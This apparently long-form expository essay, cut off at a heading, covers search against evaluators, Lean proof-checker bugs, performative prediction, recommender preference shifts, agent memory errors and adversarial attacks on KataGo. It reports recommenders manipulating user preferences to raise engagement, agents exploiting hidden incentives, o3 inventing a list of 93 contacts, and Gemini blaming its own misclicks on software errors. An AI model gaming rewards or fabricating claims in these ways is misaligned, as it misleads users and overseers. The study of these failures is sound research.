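Suppose a system generates candidates until a checker accepts one. Let *c* be the fraction of candidates that are correct and pass, and *f* the fraction that are wrong but pass anyway. The accepted candidate is then wrong with probability

*f* / (*f* + *c*).

Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct candidate and one in a million wrong ones. If a tenth of all candidates are correct, the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong is about 1 in 100,000. If only one candidate in a billion is correct, that chance rises to 99.9%, although the evaluator still accepts the same share of wrong candidates. If the evaluator accepts no wrong candidates, the accepted candidate is correct however long the search took and however strange the result. The outcome therefore depends on how accurate the evaluator is among the options where the search ends up, which its accuracy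 on typical options may not predict.

Proof checkers come close to this ideal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, is about 17 million lines long.

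The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. Separately, Rubinstein ran a second checker on the 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People could know the argument was right without having anticipated it or even being able to follow it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November and still unfinished.

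OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 looks like a natural contrast. It contained 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not.

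This contrast is very weak statistical evidence. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so even if formal proofs made no difference, the mistake would more likely than not have appeared among those without them. The better reason to trust a formal proof is that a checker verifies every step, and a sign error would make a step fail. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company will add more formal proofs as it obtains them, which should show whether the remaining manuscripts contain similar errors.

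Even a proof checker can have bugs, and a search can find them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's proof checker accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to a missing check in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that every proof has to pass. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Error rates on random proofs don't apply to a proof constructed to pass both checkers. For random proofs, if each checker wrongly accepts one in a million and their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept only one in a trillion.

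Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it. They have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent relative to set theory. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still introduce errors, so the developers also produced a version in a different programming language. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed both. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly told to.

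A correct checker can also certify the wrong theorem. Xena gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero gives a solution. OpenAI's release includes Lean code for 290 results, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis and Hansen (2026) argue that checking an AI's Lean translation doesn't guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct.

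Few problems have a checker this good. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the approach suits algorithms, proofs and code, but is limited by the available evaluators. Even for proofs, the checker tests only whether a theorem follows. Xena's author, asked by Anthropic to look at 13 million lines of AI-written code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, ran it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) because such code could in theory delete files. Those who checked the Riemann proof took a similar precaution by working from an export that contained no runnable code.

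## Systems that change the inputs they later receive

A deployed system's outputs change the world, which changes the inputs it later receives. Caruana and colleagues described a medical example in 2015. In their data, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that trusted a model fitted to these data would give such patients less care. If 1 in 100 of these patients went without aggressive treatment before and now all of them do, a rare situation has become 100 times as common, although nobody searched for it.

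This would be *self-induced distribution shift*, which is distribution shift caused by a system's own outputs or actions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites the case as a harmful example of what it calls "auto-induced distributional shift". The shift can change which inputs arrive or what the right response to an input is. If a news site's recommendations drive away sports fans, fewer of them visit. If the recommendations make another reader more interested in politics, that reader will click on different articles than before.

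### Side effects and rewarded changes

The hospital's model gains nothing from the shift it causes, so the shift is only a side effect. But if developers score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, its score rises when readers become more predictable or when unpredictable readers leave, so the score rewards the shift. The system may still never act on that reward, because a training method that uses only immediate results should miss a benefit that arrives later. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a system behaves as if the incentive weren't there. They built two small tests of whether such incentives stay hidden.

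In the supervised-learning test, the system predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best immediate prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round, but reduces it by 1 in the next round if the first number normally has a variance of 1.

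In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight in training, so the agent was supposed to defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to give up present reward for a better future input.

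Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Systems often failed them under *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement, even though each copy still learned only from immediate results.

Agents learned to cooperate even when replacement happened after every step and considered only the latest reward, so a longer evaluation period is not needed to explain the cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so habitual cooperators tend to have higher rewards than habitual defectors, and selection copies them.

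Krueger and colleagues then tested each explanation separately. They replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that maximized total reward over a set number of steps. Agents cooperated when that number was several, but not when it was one. To test correlation alone, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with no weight on the future. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. These runs started with an artificial memory of defecting twice and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this starting point, the agent always learned to defect. Q-learning can therefore reveal the incentive, but 10 runs in 30 is weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

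The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It reduced the unwanted behavior to near its ordinary level in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent still cooperated most of the time.

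### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers came back more often if they liked the top article, and seeing an article always increased their interest in its topic. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and the interests change more overall.

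This extra shift appeared only among systems with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. A developer who tested only weak versions would have wrongly concluded that population-based training also reduces shift in strong ones.

After a few hundred steps, nearly all visits typically came from one type of reader. If each type began with a tenth of the visits, none can become more than ten times as common. By the density-ratio bound, this change in the mix of readers can alone raise the rate of failures per visit at most tenfold. The bound doesn't cover the change in readers' interests, because a recommendation that was harmless to a reader at the start may later harm the same reader.

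In this simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues had thought it unsuitable here because the best recommendations may differ between copies of the site once their readers diverge. They call the simulation extremely crude, and the results held only if the reader types began about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. Still, real sites also diverge, so this failure seems more informative about practice than the success in the two small tests.

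### When retraining settles down

Developers often respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. If the model caused the shift, however, the new model will change the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears when a model with settings *θ* is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss ℓ on the data it helps to produce:

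PR(*θ*) = E_{*z* ~ *D*(*θ*)}[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)].

An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *stable* model produces data on which no other model has lower loss, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With invented numbers, suppose a forecast *f* gives an event a probability of

0.6 + 0.3(*f* − 0.5).

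If the forecast is 60%, the event happens 63% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 63%, the event then happens 63.9% of the time, and the process settles at about 64.3%, where the forecast is exactly right. However, a forecast of 75% has the lowest average squared error, even though the event then happens only 67.5% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast makes the event more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining doesn't reach this forecast because it ignores the forecast's effect on the data, whereas minimizing performative risk rewards the system for changing the outcome.

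Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three assumptions. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least *γ* as the settings move away from their best values. Its slope must change at a rate of at most *β* as the settings or the data change. And moving the settings by a distance *d* must move the data distribution by at most *εd*, where the distance between distributions is how far one would have to carry probability, on average, to turn one into the other. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so the process converges if

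*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Without any one of these conditions, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

Suppose a traffic app predicts how many minutes a side street takes, and each week replaces its prediction *θ* with the previous week's average travel time. A lower prediction attracts more drivers, which makes the trip slower. With squared error, *γ* equals *β*, so the limit on *ε* is 1.

- If the trip takes 30 − 0.5*θ* minutes, *ε* is 0.5. Starting from 10, the predictions are 25, 17.5, 21.3 and 19.4, and they converge to 20.
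- If the trip takes 50 − 1.5*θ* minutes, *ε* is 1.5. The stable prediction is again 20, but starting from 19, the predictions are 21.5, 17.8, 23.4, 14.9, 27.6 and 8.6.

The swings on a real street would eventually stop growing, because no trip can be faster than on an empty road. The street might then alternate between deserted and jammed, conditions the app's developers may not have tested, even though each update is the best possible fit to the previous week's data.

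Smaller updates would help. If the app moves its prediction only halfway toward last week's average, the error shrinks to a quarter of its size and changes sign each round. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this field, describes methods that slow retraining in a similar way. Such methods can't stabilize feedback that reinforces itself too strongly. If every extra predicted view of a video leads to 1.5 extra views, the error still grows by 25% each round when the app moves only halfway.

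Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation of credit scoring with data on 18,357 real people. They assumed that applicants would change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. The theorem's condition held only at *ε* = 0.01, so retraining can also settle where the theorem gives no guarantee. Since the researchers chose how applicants would respond, the simulation doesn't show how sensitive real borrowers are.

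Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The same happens when a forecast *f* changes an event's probability to 0.5 + 0.8(*f* − 0.5). Starting from a forecast of 90%, retraining gives 82%, then 75.6%, and eventually 50%, where the average squared error is 0.25, the worst of any forecast. A forecast of 100% would be right 90% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.10. Optimizing performative risk would therefore move the forecast to an extreme instead of to 50%.

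### Recommenders that change preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied how recommenders change what users want. Their simulated users tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy with the available content. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. A third also used reinforcement learning, but its objective gave weight to how much users would have valued the same items with their initial preferences and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

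| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gained 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but users ended up with items that were worthless by their original preferences. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less. Avoiding most of the shift reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

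Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users were more predictable when they held certain preferences, and so that reinforcement learning would exploit this. The results show what such a reward can do, but not how often real recommenders behave this way. According to the paper, nobody had measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice as of 2022.

A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users on records of their choices. They used it both to train new recommenders and to predict the sum of the three measures in the table. For the ordinary long-term recommender, the predicted total was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. For the version with the added terms, the predicted total was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The user model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the total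 for the one that moved preferences furthest, perhaps because users whose preferences had moved that far were rare in its training data.

The field evidence that Krueger and colleagues review is older and mixed. In a study of 50,000 US internet users, Flaxman and Goel found that using social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. Nguyen and colleagues found that a recommender offered users a narrower range of options over time. Neither study shows whether a system was exploiting a reward for changing its users.

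### Agents that read their own notes

Language model agents often save records of their work and consult them later, so an error can become an input. (Similar loops occur when an imitator drifts because of its own mistakes, or when developers train a model on its own output.) *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) examines this in a driving agent. The agent retrieved faulty records, imitated them and stored the results, which then influenced later tasks. It performed worse with these records than it did when the researchers replaced the stored actions with correct ones.

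Deleting a faulty record may not remove its influence on an agent. Some agents summarize their experience as general lessons, which shape later attempts and so the next set of lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only affects behavior from one that also enters a new lesson. Even if an agent writes new lessons without looking at the old ones, the old lessons may have already shaped the attempts it learns from.

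Errors can also persist outside the memory by changing what people ask next. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced both paths in experiments with two small models after researchers inserted an error. Wrong preferences persisted mainly because the memory retained them, while wrong plans significantly altered the later conversation. Errors about constraints, past decisions and user profiles generally faded sooner or fluctuated. Preference errors lasted longest in one model and plan errors in the other, so a test of one model may not predict another's behavior.

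*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested agents over longer periods by having them run a simulated vending business. Failures typically began when an agent misread its situation, such as by assuming that an order had already arrived. The agent then went off on a tangent and repeated itself, or abandoned the task. A full memory doesn't explain these failures, since performance usually stalled well after the memory had filled. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are poor evidence of how often current agents fail.

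### Records from real deployments

In the AI Village, agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals on the real internet. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews nine months of the project, which involved 19 models. While the agents were organizing an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Every other agent accepted the claim, and the group lost more than eight hours. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the general risk that other agents will record something one agent made up and base decisions on it.

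In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking the wrong buttons and recorded the failures in its memory as software errors. It then attributed the next misclick to a software error too, and spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale. Its reports also led other agents to treat their own computers as unreliable.

Shared information helped in a different task, where agents competed at games. They copied one another's choice of game and scored higher than they would have alone. Later models also did better. GPT-5.2 has not made up resources as o3 did, and Gemini 3 Pro persists through setbacks.

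Tekofsky describes these events as existence proofs, not a controlled experiment. The Village has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might not have formed the same expectation. The startup Andon Labs gave four models a radio station each, with the same starting prompt and $20, and let them run for six months. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the stations developed entirely different personalities. This experiment also had only one station per model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from chance events early on.

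### Rare states or familiar ones

Drift caused by feedback can level off rather than keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found this in text-rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, and also found that reminding the model of its goal reduced the drift. Leveling off can happen when each turn retains only part of the existing drift. For example, if each turn retains 80% of it and adds one unit, drift levels off at 5 units. If reminders lower the retained share to 60%, it levels off at 2.5. Drift would grow without limit only if each turn retained all of the existing drift or amplified it.

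A loop can still settle into a state that is very unusual by ordinary standards. Anthropic found that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly intensifies the other's tendencies. A tendency that grew by 5% with every reply would be more than 11 times as strong after 50. A person who changed the subject would interrupt that growth, so conversations with people may rarely end the same way.

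*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for such end states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final answers fell in a region characteristic of that model. The regions varied with the topic, but each model's answers lay closer to one another than to those of the nearest other model. The pattern remained when the researchers dropped the opposing roles, and when they repeated selected debates, the answers ended in similar regions. When different models debated, some models' answers shifted much more than others'. Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

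That regularity makes such states easier to find than most rare failures. If an end state occurs in 90% of long conversations between two copies of a model, a developer who runs two such conversations has a 99% chance of seeing it, while reading thousands of single answers might never reveal it.

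## Users who search for unusual behavior

People can change a system's inputs even when the system does no searching and its outputs have not altered the world. They bring it harder tasks as it improves, ask again until they like the answer, and a few deliberately look for failures. Even if the model has not changed since it passed the developer's tests, its inputs now differ from the ones in those tests.

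### Harder tasks and repeated attempts

Suppose a coding assistant fails on 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and one task in ten is hard. Overall it fails 8.5% of the time. A new version fails on only 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, so a developer who tests it on the old mix of tasks expects a failure rate of 2.9%. But users trust the new version with harder work, and soon six tasks in ten are hard. It then fails 12.4% of the time, more often than the old version did, although it is better at both kinds of task.

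Something similar has happened in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, two of the best human players, lost 1–4 and 0–3 to AI programs in 2016 and 2017, playing without a handicap. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against a program called KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, mostly by avoiding fights and protecting the lead.

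A person who asks the same question ten times and keeps the answer they like best is doing best-of-ten sampling by hand, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Rephrasing the question removes that limit. Suppose someone hopes to hear that an odd-looking mole is harmless, and a neutral question gets false reassurance once in 1,000 answers. Asking it ten times raises the chance to about 1%. A leading question, such as "My friend is a nurse and says it's nothing, right?", might get false reassurance one time in five. The person can use each disappointing answer to work out how to word the next question, even without trying to break anything.

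### Changing features to get a decision

People search more deliberately when a system decides something about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose students by the number of books in their homes, parents could fill the attic with books nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and ends up with

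*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected applicant changes their features only if switching to some acceptable set of features *y* costs less than 2. The Jury wants decisions that fit the applicant's *original* features, because buying books doesn't make an applicant a better student.

To see what moving a threshold does, suppose a school admits students by the number of books in their homes. Homes have between 0 and 200 books, with every number equally common, and students from homes with more than 100 do well. Each extra book costs 0.05, so a family will buy almost 40 to get in. If the threshold is 100 books, families with 60 to 100 buy enough to get in, and the school wrongly admits 20% of applicants. If the threshold is 140, only families who already have more than 100 will end up with enough, so the school admits exactly the students who do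 well.

The higher threshold shifts the expense onto qualified families. Those with 100 to 140 books now have to buy 20 more on average to prove they are qualified, though they already were. It also creates an unusual group of applicants, with about one in five applications now listing exactly 140 books, up from about one in 200.

The school also has to know how much changing costs. The table shows its error rate for each threshold.

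| Cost per book | Threshold of 100 | Threshold of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Too high for anyone to buy | 0% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.025 | 40% | 20% |

With the higher threshold, the 20% in the top row are good students the school rejects, and the 20% in the bottom row are weak students it admits.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold is the best rule whenever the cost of changing features equals the value assigned to the new features minus the value assigned to the old ones, and they give a fast method for learning the shift from examples. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that no fast method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve.

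Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. The method beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed the system even a little, and still did when the assumed costs of gaming were somewhat wrong. The posts were real, but the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing it.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a school can reliably keep its rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Someone who doesn't know the rule can still learn by trying things, and the best measurements of how well that works come from the game of Go.

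### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is better than any human once it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

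Researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program began with random play and a much smaller network. It first faced weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. When planning moves, it could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but it could not inspect the network's internal settings.

The first opponent trained this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games.

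So they trained another opponent against the patched version, one that gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds and captures all of it. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or roughly what one V100 graphics chip could do in six years.

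Amateurs can beat the ring opponent, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Little therefore steers its search away from the trap, much as a planning robot heads for a passage that its map wrongly shows as open. Amateurs and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

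A Go expert on the research team learned the trick by studying the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, playing normally in 2026, needed a two-stone head start from KataGo. That is a difference of eleven stones, although the two results involve different versions of the program.

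In August 2026, Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid, even when the program starts nine stones ahead (三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)). His claim matches the earlier experiments, but he gave no game records, so it is weak evidence about current versions.

### Defenses against the ring attack

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack is under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting versions and two defenses of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods,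 and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings.

The table shows how often newly trained opponents won. The 65% and 27% figures also appear on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defense | Opponent | Positions searched by the defender per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings (December 2023) | "Gift" opponent | 512 | 91% |
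| Practice on rings (December 2023) | Retrained ring opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings (December 2023) | Retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on rings (May 2024) | Newer ring opponent | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
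| Transformer | Retrained ring opponent | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's practice on rings stopped the original ring opponent, but the attack worked again after that opponent was retrained. The "gift" opponent found a different flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

In the nine-round defense, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But the defended networks learned to handle only the kinds of rings they had seen and still lost to new ones, even though the various rings look much alike to a human player and are equally easy to handle.

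The transformer result is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that trains against itself only faces an opponent with the same blind spots. They haven't tested this directly.

### Average strength and the worst opponent

Let *w*(*a*) be the chance that a program beats opponent *a*, and *p*(*a*) how often that opponent turns up. The program's ordinary record measures

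Σ *p*(*a*) *w*(*a*),

but an opponent who searches well will end up near the *a* with the lowest *w*(*a*). Suppose one opponent in 100,000 plays in a style that beats the program 97% of the time, and the program beats everyone else. Its record shows about one loss in 100,000 games. Anyone who discovers the style can beat it almost every time, and *p*(*a*), which made the record look so good, no longer matters.

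Stronger play still makes a system harder to exploit. More search by KataGo cut the ring opponent's win rate from 97% to 72%, and the defended versions took more work to beat at high levels of search. Wang and colleagues think it's plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo too much work to exploit.

It is hard to know when that point has arrived, because a failed attack shows only that one search failed. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games against the program at 512 positions per move and 4% at 4,096. A developer who had tried only this attacker might have concluded that a little more search made the program safe. The attacker from the last round, with more than five times as much training, won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 positions per move.

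### How far the Go result transfers

Wang and colleagues had advantages that few users have. They could run KataGo's network on any position and play a million games against a copy that never changed. Every game ended in a clear win or loss, and a loss used up only computing time. A company that offers a chatbot can limit how many questions each person asks, watch for suspicious patterns and update the model. Someone who rephrases a question five times also searches far less than a program that plays a million games.

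In other respects Go should be easier to defend. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker can only place stones on a board, that KataGo is far better at its task than people are, and that resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. Many people try to get around chatbots' safeguards, and *GPT-Red* (2026) found that chatbots became more robust when trained against attackers that kept learning than against fixed ones.

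An attack found with extensive access can also work without it. The ring opponent won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs it had never played. People did better with the same approach. The expert beat Leela Zero, and others have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo and several more programs. But not every attack is so easy to copy. The project's website describes one that a person could carry out when KataGo did almost no searching, but that required more and more precision as KataGo searched further.

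When users copy tricks from each other, far more people can cause failures than search for them. Suppose a service has ten million users, and only 100 of them look for flaws. If one of them finds a trick and posts it, and one user in a thousand tries it, 10,000 people will produce a failure that a random sample of the previous month's conversations would almost certainly have missed.

For users who aren't searching for unusual behavior, a system's record in ordinary use may still be a good guide. Someone who used KataGo to review games in 2021 had little reason to worry about rings of stones, because neither player was trying to build one. The same program would have been a poor choice for a tournament with prize money and published game records, because once one player found the weakness, others could learn it from the records and use it to win later games.

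## Economic relationships that fail once policy relies on them

The players who trap KataGo are trying to beat it, but people can also make a prediction fail without trying to, by adjusting to a new policy. Economists worked through this problem in the 1970s, while arguing about whether a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation.

In past data, years of high inflation tended to have low unemployment, a pattern called the Phillips curve. The forecasting models that economists used to advise governments treated it as a lasting trade-off. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the trade-off would disappear if inflation stayed high, because people would come to expect it. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) generalized this objection. An estimated relationship reflects what people chose to do under the old policy. Their best choices depend on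 the policy, so a new policy changes the relationship. The objection was not entirely original, but Lucas explained it so forcefully that it soon became known as the Lucas critique (Uneasy Money, *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, 2013).

### A Phillips curve that stops working

Consider an invented economy in which unemployment falls below its normal rate of 6% only when inflation exceeds what people expect:

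unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

This could happen because workers agree to wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than the workers expected, their labor becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, and firms hire more people.

For decades, inflation has jumped unpredictably between 0% and 6%, with every whole number equally common. People can do no better than to expect the average, 3%. An economist who fits a line to these years will find that

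unemployment = 7.5 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits every year perfectly and implies that 5% inflation brings 5% unemployment, so the government holds inflation at 5%. Suppose people notice that inflation has stopped fluctuating and move their expectation halfway toward 5% each year.

| Year of the new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted by the line | Actual unemployment |
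|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 5.75% |
| 4 | 5% | 4.75% | 5% | 5.88% |
| Eventually | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The policy lowers unemployment in its first year, but the effect then fades. Its total effect over all years equals one year of unemployment at two points below normal, and the higher inflation remains. If the government had announced the policy in advance and people had believed it, unemployment would not have fallen at all. To keep unemployment at 5%, the government would have to push inflation two points above what people expect every year, to 5%, then 6%, then 7%. Returning inflation to 3% once people expect 5% would raise unemployment to 7%.

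The economist's short-term forecasts could still look good. If the economist corrects the line each year by the size of the last error, the forecasts miss by half a point in the second year, a quarter in the third and an eighth in the fourth. Lucas saw that real forecasters did much the same when they refitted their equations often and adjusted them after recent errors. He thought the critique would matter only occasionally for short-term forecasting but was fundamental for comparing policies, because a good forecasting record was no reason to trust a model's policy comparisons.

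Lucas's own version of the Phillips curve has a different mechanism. A firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. It should produce more only in the first case, so it attributes part of the surprise to its own market and responds to that part. If *τ*² is the variance of prices in individual markets around the general level, and *σ*² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected, the part is

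*τ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²).

When the two variances are equal, firms respond to half of any surprise. If the government causes enough surprise inflation to make *σ* three times *τ*, they respond to only a tenth. So a government can't avoid the problem by making its policy erratic, because firms respond less when surprises are frequent.

Economists had tried to test Friedman and Phelps's claim by simulating permanent inflation in their estimated models, and the results all contradicted it. Lucas showed why such tests could not settle the question. Suppose that half of any change in inflation normally carries over into the next period. A regression that includes past inflation will then find a "long-run" effect on output half as large as the immediate one, even if sustained inflation has no effect on output.

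### A familiar policy in an unfamiliar state

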